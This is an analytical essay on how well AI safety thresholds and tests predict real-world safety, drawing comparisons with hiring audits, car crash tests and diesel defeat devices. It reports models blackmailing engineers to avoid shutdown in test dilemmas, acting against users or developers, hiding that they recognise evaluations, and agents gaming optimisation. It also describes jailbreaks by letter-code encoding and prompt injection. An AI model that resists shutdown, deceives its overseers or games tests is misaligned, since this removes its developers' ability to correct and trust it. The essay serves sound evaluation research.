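xAI did better on its limit of 1 answer in 20, at least when users asked plainly. The cards for Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast report answer rates of 0 or 1 percent, but on a different set of requests about crime in general. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that it had run this test only in English, although it had described the set as covering six languages. With all six, Grok 4.1 answered 7 percent of the requests with reasoning and 5 percent without, so it would have missed the threshold if the threshold had applied to this set. An outside evaluator might have caught the mistake sooner.

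The Grok 4.1 card also has the first figures on restricted biology and chemistry. xAI's input filter missed 3 percent of the biology questions and none of the chemistry questions. When the questions came with a prompt injection (text meant to hijack the system), it missed 20 percent in biology and 12 percent in chemistry. The framework didn't say whether its limit applied under attack, which could decide whether these results were a pass or a clear failure. The answer rate for the whole system was probably lower, since the model can refuse a question that the filter lets through.

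With all safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9 percent of dangerous biology questions and 96.7 percent of dangerous chemistry questions, and Grok 4.6 refused all of them. Grok 4.6 complied with 0.04 percent of xAI's standard set of jailbreaks, down from 0.73 percent for Grok 4.5, but it complied with 3.9 percent of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, up from 1.5 percent.

### Whether MASK measures the right risk

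The critics' deeper objection is that a MASK score is very little evidence of whether developers could lose control of a model. A model that lies because its instructions give it a role that calls for lying is doing roughly what it was told. The fear is that a model will deceive its own developer to pursue something nobody asked for. A very obedient model could do badly on MASK and still be easy to control, while a scheming one could answer every question honestly because it had no reason to lie. Even if MASK were a good measure, it's hard to see why lying 49 percent of the time would be acceptable.

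xAI's framework gives a partial answer. The company argued that exact scenarios for loss of control are speculative and hard to specify, so it measures tendencies that might make them worse, and deception is an obvious candidate. It acknowledged that realistic tests are difficult to build and that a model may change its behavior if it recognises one. It also pointed out that Grok answers questions in public on the social network X, where people can see and report bad behavior. This helps with falsehoods that readers can spot, but not with what an agent does inside a company's computers.

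Using an imperfect measure is reasonable when no good one exists, but by April 2026 xAI had a measure closer to the feared behavior. Its audit of Grok 4.20 put the model in detailed scenarios and recorded how often it worked against its user (14 percent) or against xAI (4 percent). Both rates were lower than Grok 4's. These scenarios are artificial too, and some gave the model evidence of terrible wrongdoing by the people it worked for, but they at least test for disobedience. xAI set no threshold for these tests.

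### A standard that held back a release

OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks.

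Giving up a release is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is much better evidence that a standard affects what a company does than a series of passing scores. It is not evidence that a numerical threshold led to the decision, because a company's standard can also be a judgement. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to delay. Customers who give an agent access to their email and files will notice if it exceeds its instructions, so the company bears a fairly large share of that harm.

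In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that month. The changes OpenAI made between the two models matter more for the choice of method than the delay. Training a model against the tests it had failed would probably raise its score fastest. Finding out why it deceived people might take much longer but protect better in new situations. It is unclear which OpenAI did.

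### The dispute over a perplexity limit

OpenAI has also proposed thresholds for the whole industry. The Next Web (November 2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, want AI labs to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggest basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The idea of using perplexity came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

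For a text of *N* words, perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came in position *i*. (In practice, testers use word fragments.) A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

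This proposal limits a model's capability rather than the harm it does. Perplexity doesn't show whether a model refuses to help with a weapon or whether it lies, and adding an excellent filter doesn't change the score. Harm is considered only when somebody judges whether the safeguards are adequate, which raises all the earlier problems of choosing a test. The proposal's advantage over a refusal rate is that a developer can't meet it by attaching a keyword list to a dangerous model.

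Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

A developer could game a perplexity measure by adding a step that makes all of a model's predictions less confident. Suppose the model gives each correct word a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. If the added step lowers that probability to 1/8, perplexity doubles to 8, but the model still ranks the words in the same order and can do the same work. A careful tester could probably detect this particular trick.

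Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning predicts how a threshold would steer developers' choice of method. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, so it lowers perplexity almost by definition. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, which can make it far more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab at the limit would therefore have a reason to do less pretraining and more reinforcement learning. This could matter for safety, since Moonshot traced part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's growing skill at hacking to its reinforcement learning.

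Nobody has tested the prediction, because no lab has yet worked under such a limit. Kaplan also works for a competitor of OpenAI, but he did not reject a shared measure. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. His post also gives evidence against the obvious alternative, a limit on training compute. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

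## Evidence from older thresholds in hiring software and cars

AI thresholds are too recent to have much of a track record, but regulators and insurers have tested other things against fixed standards for decades. In a few cases, someone later measured what the test had left out. The most useful of these cases concern hiring tests, car crashes and diesel exhaust.

### The four-fifths guideline

The four-fifths figure comes from joint guidelines that four US federal agencies issued in 1978 for judging hiring tests that put one group at a disadvantage, whether or not the employer meant them to. If 50 percent of white applicants pass a screening test, the pass rate for every other racial group should be at least four-fifths of that, or 40 percent. If only 35 percent of Black applicants pass, the ratio is 0.7, and the agencies would generally regard that as evidence of "adverse impact".

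An employer with a ratio below 0.8 could keep its test but was expected to validate it by showing that it measured something the job required. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that validation was complex and costly, and that the agencies didn't require it if a test had no adverse impact. The guideline in effect excused employers who met its outcome threshold from a process rule. Employers therefore had a strong reason to reach 0.8 but, apart from wanting good staff, little reason to check whether the test picked the right people.

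The ratio is also crude because it ignores the number of applicants. A firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women has the same ratio, 0.67, as one that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have seemed to discriminate against men. Even at the larger firm, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the firm treated both groups alike.

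US courts have mostly preferred tests of statistical significance for this reason. The Supreme Court observed in 1988 that the four-fifths figure was only a rule of thumb for courts. Raghavan and Kim write that a court can find disparate impact, the legal term for this kind of discrimination, even when the ratio is above 0.8, and can decline to find it when the ratio is lower.

### Building to the ratio

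Vendors of hiring software designed their products to meet the four-fifths threshold anyway. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) examined the public claims of 18 companies that sell software for screening applicants and found that the four-fifths rule significantly affected their practices. These claims cover only what the companies chose to disclose, but one vendor, pymetrics, let outsiders look at its code.

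*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how pymetrics made a model for each employer. Typically, 50 to 100 of the employer's best workers in a role played a dozen short online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. The company then trained a fairly simple statistical model to distinguish their play from that of people in general. Applicants played the same games, and the model recommended those who played most like these employees.

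Before releasing a model, pymetrics ran it on a separate set of more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and race, and divided the lowest group pass rate by the highest. The company searched combinations of game features for those that predicted well with little bias, then released the best-performing model with a ratio of at least 0.8. If no model passed, staff could work with the employer to redefine what a good employee was, or give up. This choice has the same form as the earlier minimisation problem, except that pymetrics maximised accuracy instead of minimising cost.

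Four researchers from Northeastern University audited this process in summer 2020. They read the code and fed it deliberately skewed data, as a dishonest employer might, but couldn't get a biased model past the checks. They also found that the software let a data scientist skip the checks and upload a model anyway. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors thought this reasonable and concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

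Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant that the university received before there were any findings, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. The audit's narrow scope seems more important than its funding. The auditors agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule. They also didn't investigate whether the games predict job performance, or audit the company's yearly checks on models already in use.

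The rule may even have discouraged pymetrics from doing more than it required. The company was interested in testing combined groups, such as Black women, which the regulators' categories don't cover. But making a model fairer to those groups might make it less accurate. According to Wilson and colleagues, choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could create grounds for a legal dispute. That risk gives a developer a reason to stop at the threshold even if going further would add no development cost.

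### What happened with real applicants

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The company had no power to edit or veto the research. Across all positions, its models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which comfortably passes the four-fifths rule.

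The results look worse when each position is examined separately. Among positions with enough data, 10.6 percent had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3 percent on Asian applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to the positions that disadvantaged them. The researchers counted a position only if its ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. Without that correction, 17.6 percent of positions would have counted as having an adverse impact on Black applicants.

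The most likely explanation is that applicants for a particular job differ from the general pool of past players on which pymetrics tested its models. Wilson and colleagues had warned that they couldn't check whether that pool was representative. The cutoffs differed too. Before release, pymetrics calculated pass rates at the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores, while Bommasani and colleagues counted every applicant who scored above 0.5. Some employers also had customised models. The company said it replaced models that failed on real applicants, so some of the failures may have been temporary.

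These figures don't prove that any employer broke the law, since an employer can defend a test that the job requires. About 60 percent of applicants didn't state their race, and Bommasani and colleagues expect that this led them to underestimate the problem.

The rule can fail to detect discrimination by hiring software when an audit pools results from different jobs. If a vendor's software recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its overall rates for men and women could still be equal. The 1978 guidelines apply to each job separately, but New York City's guidance on auditing hiring algorithms appears to let a vendor merge data from many employers. China's pass rates for chatbots have a similar weakness, because a model can fail badly on one topic and still pass by doing well on the others.

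### Searching for a model that looks fair

A developer that tries many models and keeps one that passes may simply have found a model that suits the test data. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) call this discrimination-hacking, or d-hacking, after p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A developer can d-hack deliberately or by accident.

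They demonstrated it with four common types of model, all trained to reduce the gap between their selection rates for men and women. They randomly split the data into training and testing sets ten times. With mortgage data from Boston, logistic regression had an average gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 9 to 11 for the others. But in one of the ten splits, its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A developer that reported only that split could present logistic regression as the fairest type, even though it was the least fair on average.

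Their other example, with German credit data, is less convincing. Logistic regression again looked best in one division, with a gap of 0.8 points, but the four types' average gaps were all between 8 and 9.3 points, so no type was much less fair than the others.

Black and colleagues also trained models on data from one part of Boston and tested them on another. The gap for logistic regression grew from 8.7 to 30.6 points. For a support vector machine, the type of model pymetrics used, it grew only from 1.1 to 2.7 points. But in a similar experiment with income data, the support vector machine's gap grew from 3.3 to 11.5 points, so that type was no safer in general. In both experiments, the gap grew for all four types of model.

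This is evidence that d-hacking is possible, but not that any vendor has done it. For pymetrics, chance was probably a smaller problem than any difference between its test group and the real applicants. If the test group had about 2,000 people of each race, chance would typically shift the ratio by about 0.03, so repeated searching might turn a true ratio of 0.77 into a pass but would be very unlikely to do the same for 0.65. A difference between the two groups could shift the ratio much more, and testing more past players wouldn't reduce that shift.

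### The guideline's legal standing in 2026

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law on workplace discrimination, plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines, though other agencies could continue to use them. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review. Such an agenda states the agency's intent and doesn't change the law, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins notes. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review, but no final rule seems to have appeared by early December.

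The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in June, concluding that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent (Knappenberger 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). Such opinions guide the executive branch but don't bind the courts.

Congress has not changed the statute behind the guidelines. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Civil Rights Act's disparate impact provisions still protect workers from unfair AI hiring tools. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and they can win even against a job-related test if they identify a less discriminatory alternative. HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* describes one suit,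 Mobley v. Workday, in which a federal judge is considering whether a software company is liable for how its algorithms filter candidates.

If the EEOC rescinded the guideline, vendors' response would at least help show why they build to the 0.8 threshold. If they continued, customers and lawsuits were probably the main pressure on them. If they stopped, the guideline mattered more than its weak legal status suggests.

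### A crash test on one side of the car

In a white paper on removing bias, pymetrics (2023) wrote that an AI audit should work much like a new car's safety tests. Car safety tests provide the clearest evidence that manufacturers design for what a test measures.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, crashes cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Its ratings have no legal force, but manufacturers want a good rating for their advertising. In 2012 it added a "small overlap" test, in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The barrier misses most of the car's main front structure, so other parts, including the frame around the occupants, have to absorb the energy.

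At first, only about 10 percent of vehicles got a good rating, and 40 percent got a poor one. Manufacturers responded quickly. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 of them changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those then earned a good rating.

In 2016 IIHS ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs. All seven had a good rating for the driver.

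| SUV | Structure looked the same on both sides? | How far the barrier pushed into the passenger side, compared with the driver's | Passenger rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Yes | Slightly further | Good |
| Buick Encore | Yes | About the same | Acceptable |
| Honda CR-V | Yes | Slightly further | Acceptable |
| Mazda CX-5 | Yes | Substantially further | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue | No | 10 inches further | Marginal |
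| Subaru Forester | Yes | Substantially further | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 | No | 13 inches further | Poor |

The RAV4's door came open, so in a real crash the passenger could have been thrown out. An inspector couldn't have predicted all these results by looking at the cars. The Forester and CX-5 appeared symmetrical even with their bumper covers off, but IIHS thinks their manufacturers probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side only.

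Cars are never perfectly symmetrical, and the supports for the steering wheel and pedals stiffen the driver's side a little. But IIHS ruled out a general weakness on the passenger side by running an older test on that side of the RAV4 and the CR-V. In that test, 40 percent of the car's width hits the barrier. Both cars did about as well as on the driver's side and would have earned a good rating.

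Becky Mueller, the IIHS engineer who led the study, explained that manufacturers design many models for the world market, and countries that drive on the left run the older test on the other side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it tested only one side. The RAV4 therefore protected occupants well on both sides in the older test's type of crash, but only on the tested side in a small overlap crash. Two cars are a tiny sample, but the comparison holds the manufacturer and model constant. No evidence from AI developers is nearly as well controlled. The comparison also supports the earlier argument that robust methods are more worthwhile when one design has to satisfy several rules.

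The pattern doesn't imply that Toyota or Nissan acted in bad faith. David Zuby, the chief research officer at IIHS, said the institute had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles sooner. That order was sensible, because every car has a driver and many have no front passenger. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the US in 2014, and four years after the test began, some manufacturers still hadn't improved the passenger side.

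### What happened once IIHS rated the passenger side

The study came with a warning that IIHS might start rating passenger protection. IIHS published the first ratings, for 13 midsize cars, in October 2017. Ten were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers*. No car's structure was rated marginal or poor, and the remaining problems were mostly with airbags and seat belts. Mueller said some manufacturers had clearly been paying attention.

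Midsize cars may have been better than small SUVs to begin with, so these figures don't measure the improvement exactly. But by 2023, virtually every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

Even the one-sided test seems to have saved lives. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared driver deaths with the number of drivers in police-recorded frontal crashes. Drivers of cars rated good were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11 percent for cars rated acceptable and 5 percent for cars rated marginal, though the 5 percent figure could be due to chance.

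The effect on the crashes that the test imitates is probably larger, because US crash records don't identify small overlap crashes and the study had to include all frontal ones. But the study came from the organisation that runs the test. Teoh and Monfort adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash, but they don't list the car's age, so some of the 12 percent may come from other improvements in newer cars.

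Cars rated acceptable did almost as well as those rated good. Most of the measurable benefit came from getting cars out of the bottom two grades, so a manufacturer's hard work to move a car from acceptable to good may have helped its advertising more than its customers' safety.

### Diesel engines and test detection

Diesel manufacturers not only built engines for the test but also made them run differently outside it. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Nash, compares two cases. In the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited emissions from truck engines and tested them in a laboratory at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines met the limit in the laboratory, but after a truck had been on the open road for some time, its computer changed the engine's settings to improve fuel economy and responsiveness, which raised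 emissions.

The EPA sued the leading manufacturers in 1998, and they agreed to pay $83 million. By then the trucks had emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone. According to one estimate, this pollution was like adding 65 million cars a year to the roads and may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

Volkswagen did much the same with its diesel cars for nearly seven years, until 2015. Its software apparently detected when a car was connected to laboratory equipment. On the road, the cars emitted about 40 times the permitted amount of pollution. This cost the company $14.7 billion. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* points out that regulators found out only because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road.

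Toyota's test result was true, but it covered only one kind of crash. A RAV4 that hits a tree with its driver-side corner at 40 miles per hour protects the driver as well as it did in the test. By contrast, a Volkswagen would have polluted more on the road than in the laboratory even if it were driven in exactly the same way, because its software responded to the test itself. US law allowed manufacturers to choose any technology that met the emissions limit but expressly banned "defeat devices", which turn down emission controls outside the test.

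The truck engines are harder to classify. Their computers reacted to long periods of driving, which the laboratory test didn't include, and the manufacturers denied that this was a defeat device. The EPA settled, so no court decided the question. The size of the fine clearly didn't deter Volkswagen. Coglianese and Nash argue in *The Law of the Test* (2017), their longer study of the truck case, that the freedom to choose a method practically encourages firms to find ways of passing that defeat the rule's purpose.

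### What carries over to AI

AI developers probably also tend to fix what a test measures and neglect closely related problems, because this tendency depends on incentives rather than technology. The equivalent of comparing the two sides of a car would be to ask a chatbot the same forbidden questions in a language the official test uses and in one it doesn't. If the chatbot did much better in the tested language, that would suggest the developer had worked mainly on that language, although a shortage of training text in the other could also explain the difference.

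D-hacking applies directly to chatbots, since hiring models are themselves AI. Chatbot developers also train many versions and choose among them, often using much smaller tests than pymetrics did. Testing ten equally safe versions raises the odds that one passes by luck, just as retaking a test does. If each version refuses 93 percent of forbidden questions in the long run and is tested on its own random set of 300, at least one will reach 95 percent about two times in three, though it would be no safer than the other nine.

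The quick repair of the passenger side is less likely to carry over to AI. Manufacturers already knew how to strengthen the right side of a car because they had just done it on the left. If a regulator began testing chatbots in more languages, developers could probably respond similarly. But nobody has an equally reliable method for making a model resist attacks that no one has thought of yet.

An untested weakness is also more dangerous in AI than in cars when there are attackers. A RAV4 with one strong side still protected its occupants in many crashes, because no one was aiming for the weaker side. People who want forbidden answers from a chatbot search for its weaknesses and can tell everyone else what they find.

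The legal distinction between designing for a test and detecting it would still work for some AI products. A developer that adds the test's vocabulary to its filter is designing for the test, since the filter blocks those words for every user, but one that loosens the filter outside tests is doing what Volkswagen did. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised laboratory tests, so investigators could find the software and hold someone responsible. A language model might learn to recognise tests and behave better in them without anyone intending it, a possibility that xAI acknowledged in its framework. A ban on defeat devices wouldn't obviously cover that, and reading the developer's code wouldn't reveal it.

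## Whether passing the test predicts safety outside it

IIHS found what its crash test missed by hitting the other side of the same cars. Researchers can run a similar check on an AI model that does well on one safety test by giving it another test of the same property, with different wording, a different format or a determined attacker. In some of these experiments nearly all of the apparent safety carried over, while in others most of it disappeared.

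### Why a model can learn the test and miss the property

Safety training rewards a model for using any feature that separates the examples it should refuse from the rest. That feature may be the danger of the request, or it may be a word, a format or a topic.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on harmless questions and 1,000 forbidden ones. Of the forbidden questions, 990 contain a word from a short list, and none of the harmless ones do. A chatbot that refuses whenever a question contains a listed word gets 99 percent of the forbidden questions right, and one that recognises dangerous requests gets them all right, so only ten examples favour the better chatbot. If the official test draws its questions from the same source, the two will score about 99 and 100 percent. But if only 60 percent of forbidden requests in real use contain a listed word, the first chatbot will refuse only 60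 percent of them. The developer needs more examples of dangerous requests without a listed word, such as a weapons question in innocent vocabulary, and of harmless requests with one, such as a question about bath bombs.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case involving Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Nearly all of their safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no software tools. That had been enough for chatbots, but when acting as agents in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of the training's effect depended on the name.

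### The generalization gap

The generalization gap is the score on the official test minus the score on a held-out or altered test of the same property:

*G* = *S*(official) − *S*(altered)

*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from which one can calculate how well passing a safety test predicts safety outside it. The researchers rewrote questions in a simple code that swaps each letter for another by a fixed rule, which keeps the meaning the same. Models can't use this code without help, so the researchers first taught it to them, either by fine-tuning or by putting examples in the prompt. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests in plain English and in code, and decoded the answers before grading them.

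| Model | How it learned the code | Safe answers, plain English | Safe answers, code | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Examples in the prompt | 100% | 88.0% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Examples in the prompt | 97.7% | 57.0% | 40.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Fine-tuning | 86.7% | 25.7% | 61.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning | 96.3% | 32.3% | 64.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuning | 96.3% | 33.0% | 63.3 |
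| Gemma 7B | Fine-tuning | 81.3% | 30.3% | 51.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Fine-tuning | 19.7% | 22.0% | −2.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash would have met a 95 percent threshold in plain English, yet it gave harmful answers to 43 percent of the requests in code. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the gap between the two results is about ten points either way, so chance can't explain it. Confusion doesn't explain it either, because the model's scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths changed by at most 7.3 points when the questions were in code. GPT-4.1 mini's scores changed by less than 10 points, but Qwen's maths score fell from 75 to 5 percent. Mistral has almost no gap only because it also answered most of the harmful requests in plain English, so a small gap is reassuring only if the official score is high.

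The results for the fine-tuned models probably overstate the problem. Their fine-tuning data included some encoded harmful examples, and the fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1 mini's rate of harmful answers in plain English from 0 to 13.3 percent. Li, Sovrano and colleagues also found a gap after fine-tuning on harmless text alone, but Gemini and Claude provide better evidence because their weights didn't change. Ordinary users don't write in letter codes, and more ordinary changes to prompts may matter less. The Tongji team's altered prompts lowered the Chinese models' average compliance by about 6 points.

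### Training on the test, and on something else

Kutasov and colleagues studied what happens when a developer trains a model on cases like those it will be tested on. Their test consisted of three kinds of fictional dilemma in which an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average. They then fine-tuned copies of it on different datasets and ran the test again.

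| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

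Surprisingly, training on roughly 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations very similar to those in the test removed only about a third of the misbehavior. To get better examples, the researchers then gave the model extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to be open about uncertainty and keep to society's rules, and deleted the instructions before training. In these examples, the AI weighed its obligations instead of merely declining to misbehave.

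In the advice data, the AI advises users and makes no decision of its own. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude wrote the questions and drafted the answers, then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution, a long statement of how Claude should think and behave.

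The advice data and the larger set of dilemmas look equally good on the test, so a developer with only the official score could not have told the resulting models apart. Their results differed in Anthropic's automated audit, which checks for a wider range of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misalignment in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall.

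The more robust dataset was also about 28 times smaller, so using it took less computing. But Anthropic had to try many datasets to find it, and a developer that already had a passing score would not need to search.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the topic, because the examples resembling the test apparently never went through the final rewriting that the advice did. When the researchers left out that step for the advice, misbehavior rose to 19 percent, barely better than with no training. The examples resembling the test might have carried over better to other situations if they had been rewritten too, in which case the quality of the explanations matters more than whether the data resembles the test.

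Anthropic trained two of its commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas like the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one jailbreak, but they object to using it on a test that represents a much broader problem.

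Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, so a score can reflect the test setting even if the developer didn't intend it to. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* attributes Sonnet 4.5's apparently perfect results on alignment tests to the model recognising the tests. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

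### Documents and stories about well-behaved AI

Kutasov and colleagues also tried training without example conversations of the desired behavior. They had Claude write documents about its constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. The researchers trained a model on this text before a general round of chat training.

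The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. It started higher than in the other experiment because this figure covers only blackmail and comes from a different starting model. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. In a smaller model, the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. But this approach needed a lot of text, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, over a hundred times the size of the advice dataset.

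OpenAI got a less encouraging result from a similar method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared a model trained on documents about aligned AI with one trained on documents about misaligned AI. Their scores did not differ substantially in realistic chat and agent tests. The documents about misaligned AI made behavior worse in situations close to those they described, but that effect tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning.

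Anthropic's documents and stories may have worked better because the documents described a specific character in great detail and the stories gave that character's reasons. But the companies also used different models, tests and later training, any of which could explain the disagreement. OpenAI describes its results as early and hopes that other versions of the method will carry over better.

Anthropic ran the Claude experiments on its own small and medium-sized models, with its own tests, and says it doesn't fully understand why the methods work. The researchers also compared many datasets on the same three kinds of dilemma, so the best score may slightly overstate how well the winning dataset works, just as repeated searching inflates the best score in hiring software.

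Seven months later, their colleague Jack Lindsey was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than a measurement, but it deserves some weight because Anthropic has commercial reasons to say the opposite.

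### Grades with and without an attack

Altering a test with deliberate attacks makes it harder still. In the broadest comparison, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the industry consortium MLCommons graded 39 publicly available AI systems on its AILuminate safety test, then graded them again after applying widely known jailbreak techniques to the prompts.

Of the 39 systems, 35 received a lower grade under attack. Twenty-nine fell by one grade and six by two, including five that went from Good to Poor. The other four kept their grade. Three systems were graded Very Good, the second-highest of five grades, without an attack, but none was graded above Good under attack.

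The grades are broad, so a one-grade drop can reflect a small change in the rate of unsafe answers. But the five systems that fell two grades, from Good to Poor, at least doubled their rate, because Good ends at 23.1 percent unsafe answers on MLCommons' scale and Poor begins at 46.3 percent.

MLCommons calls the difference a "Resilience Gap" and acknowledges that the test covers only single messages in English and that the automatic grader makes mistakes. It also hid the systems' names, so outsiders can't check whether the gap was smaller for systems with filters than for those that relied on safety training. MLCommons planned a full version of the test for early 2026, but no results seem to have appeared.

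### Training that did carry over

The best evidence on the other side comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For up to 48 hours, the agents repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and looked at the scores.

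For each fault, the agents had to improve three to five different tests at once. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that achieved 80 percent of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 percent. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know there was another, held-out test.

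In this setting, better test scores predicted better behaviour outside the test. On all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out test. The methods chosen for further checks also did better in almost all of the automated audits, which ran for up to five turns of conversation, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods with higher scores on the optimised tests tended to do better in the audits too.

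Beating an untrained model is a modest standard, though, and the agents worked under rules that most developers don't face and that an outcome threshold alone doesn't impose. A monitoring program rejected methods that used test data. Chen and colleagues also threw out the 2.4 percent of runs in which they detected cheating, such as building training data to imitate a test or resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score.

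One trial used a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying to improve it. According to Anthropic, the retrained model nearly matched the alignment scores of the company's production models after training on only about 2,400 examples. But these scores cover the same ten faults that the training was meant to fix, so they don't establish that the model was as safe as the released version in other respects.

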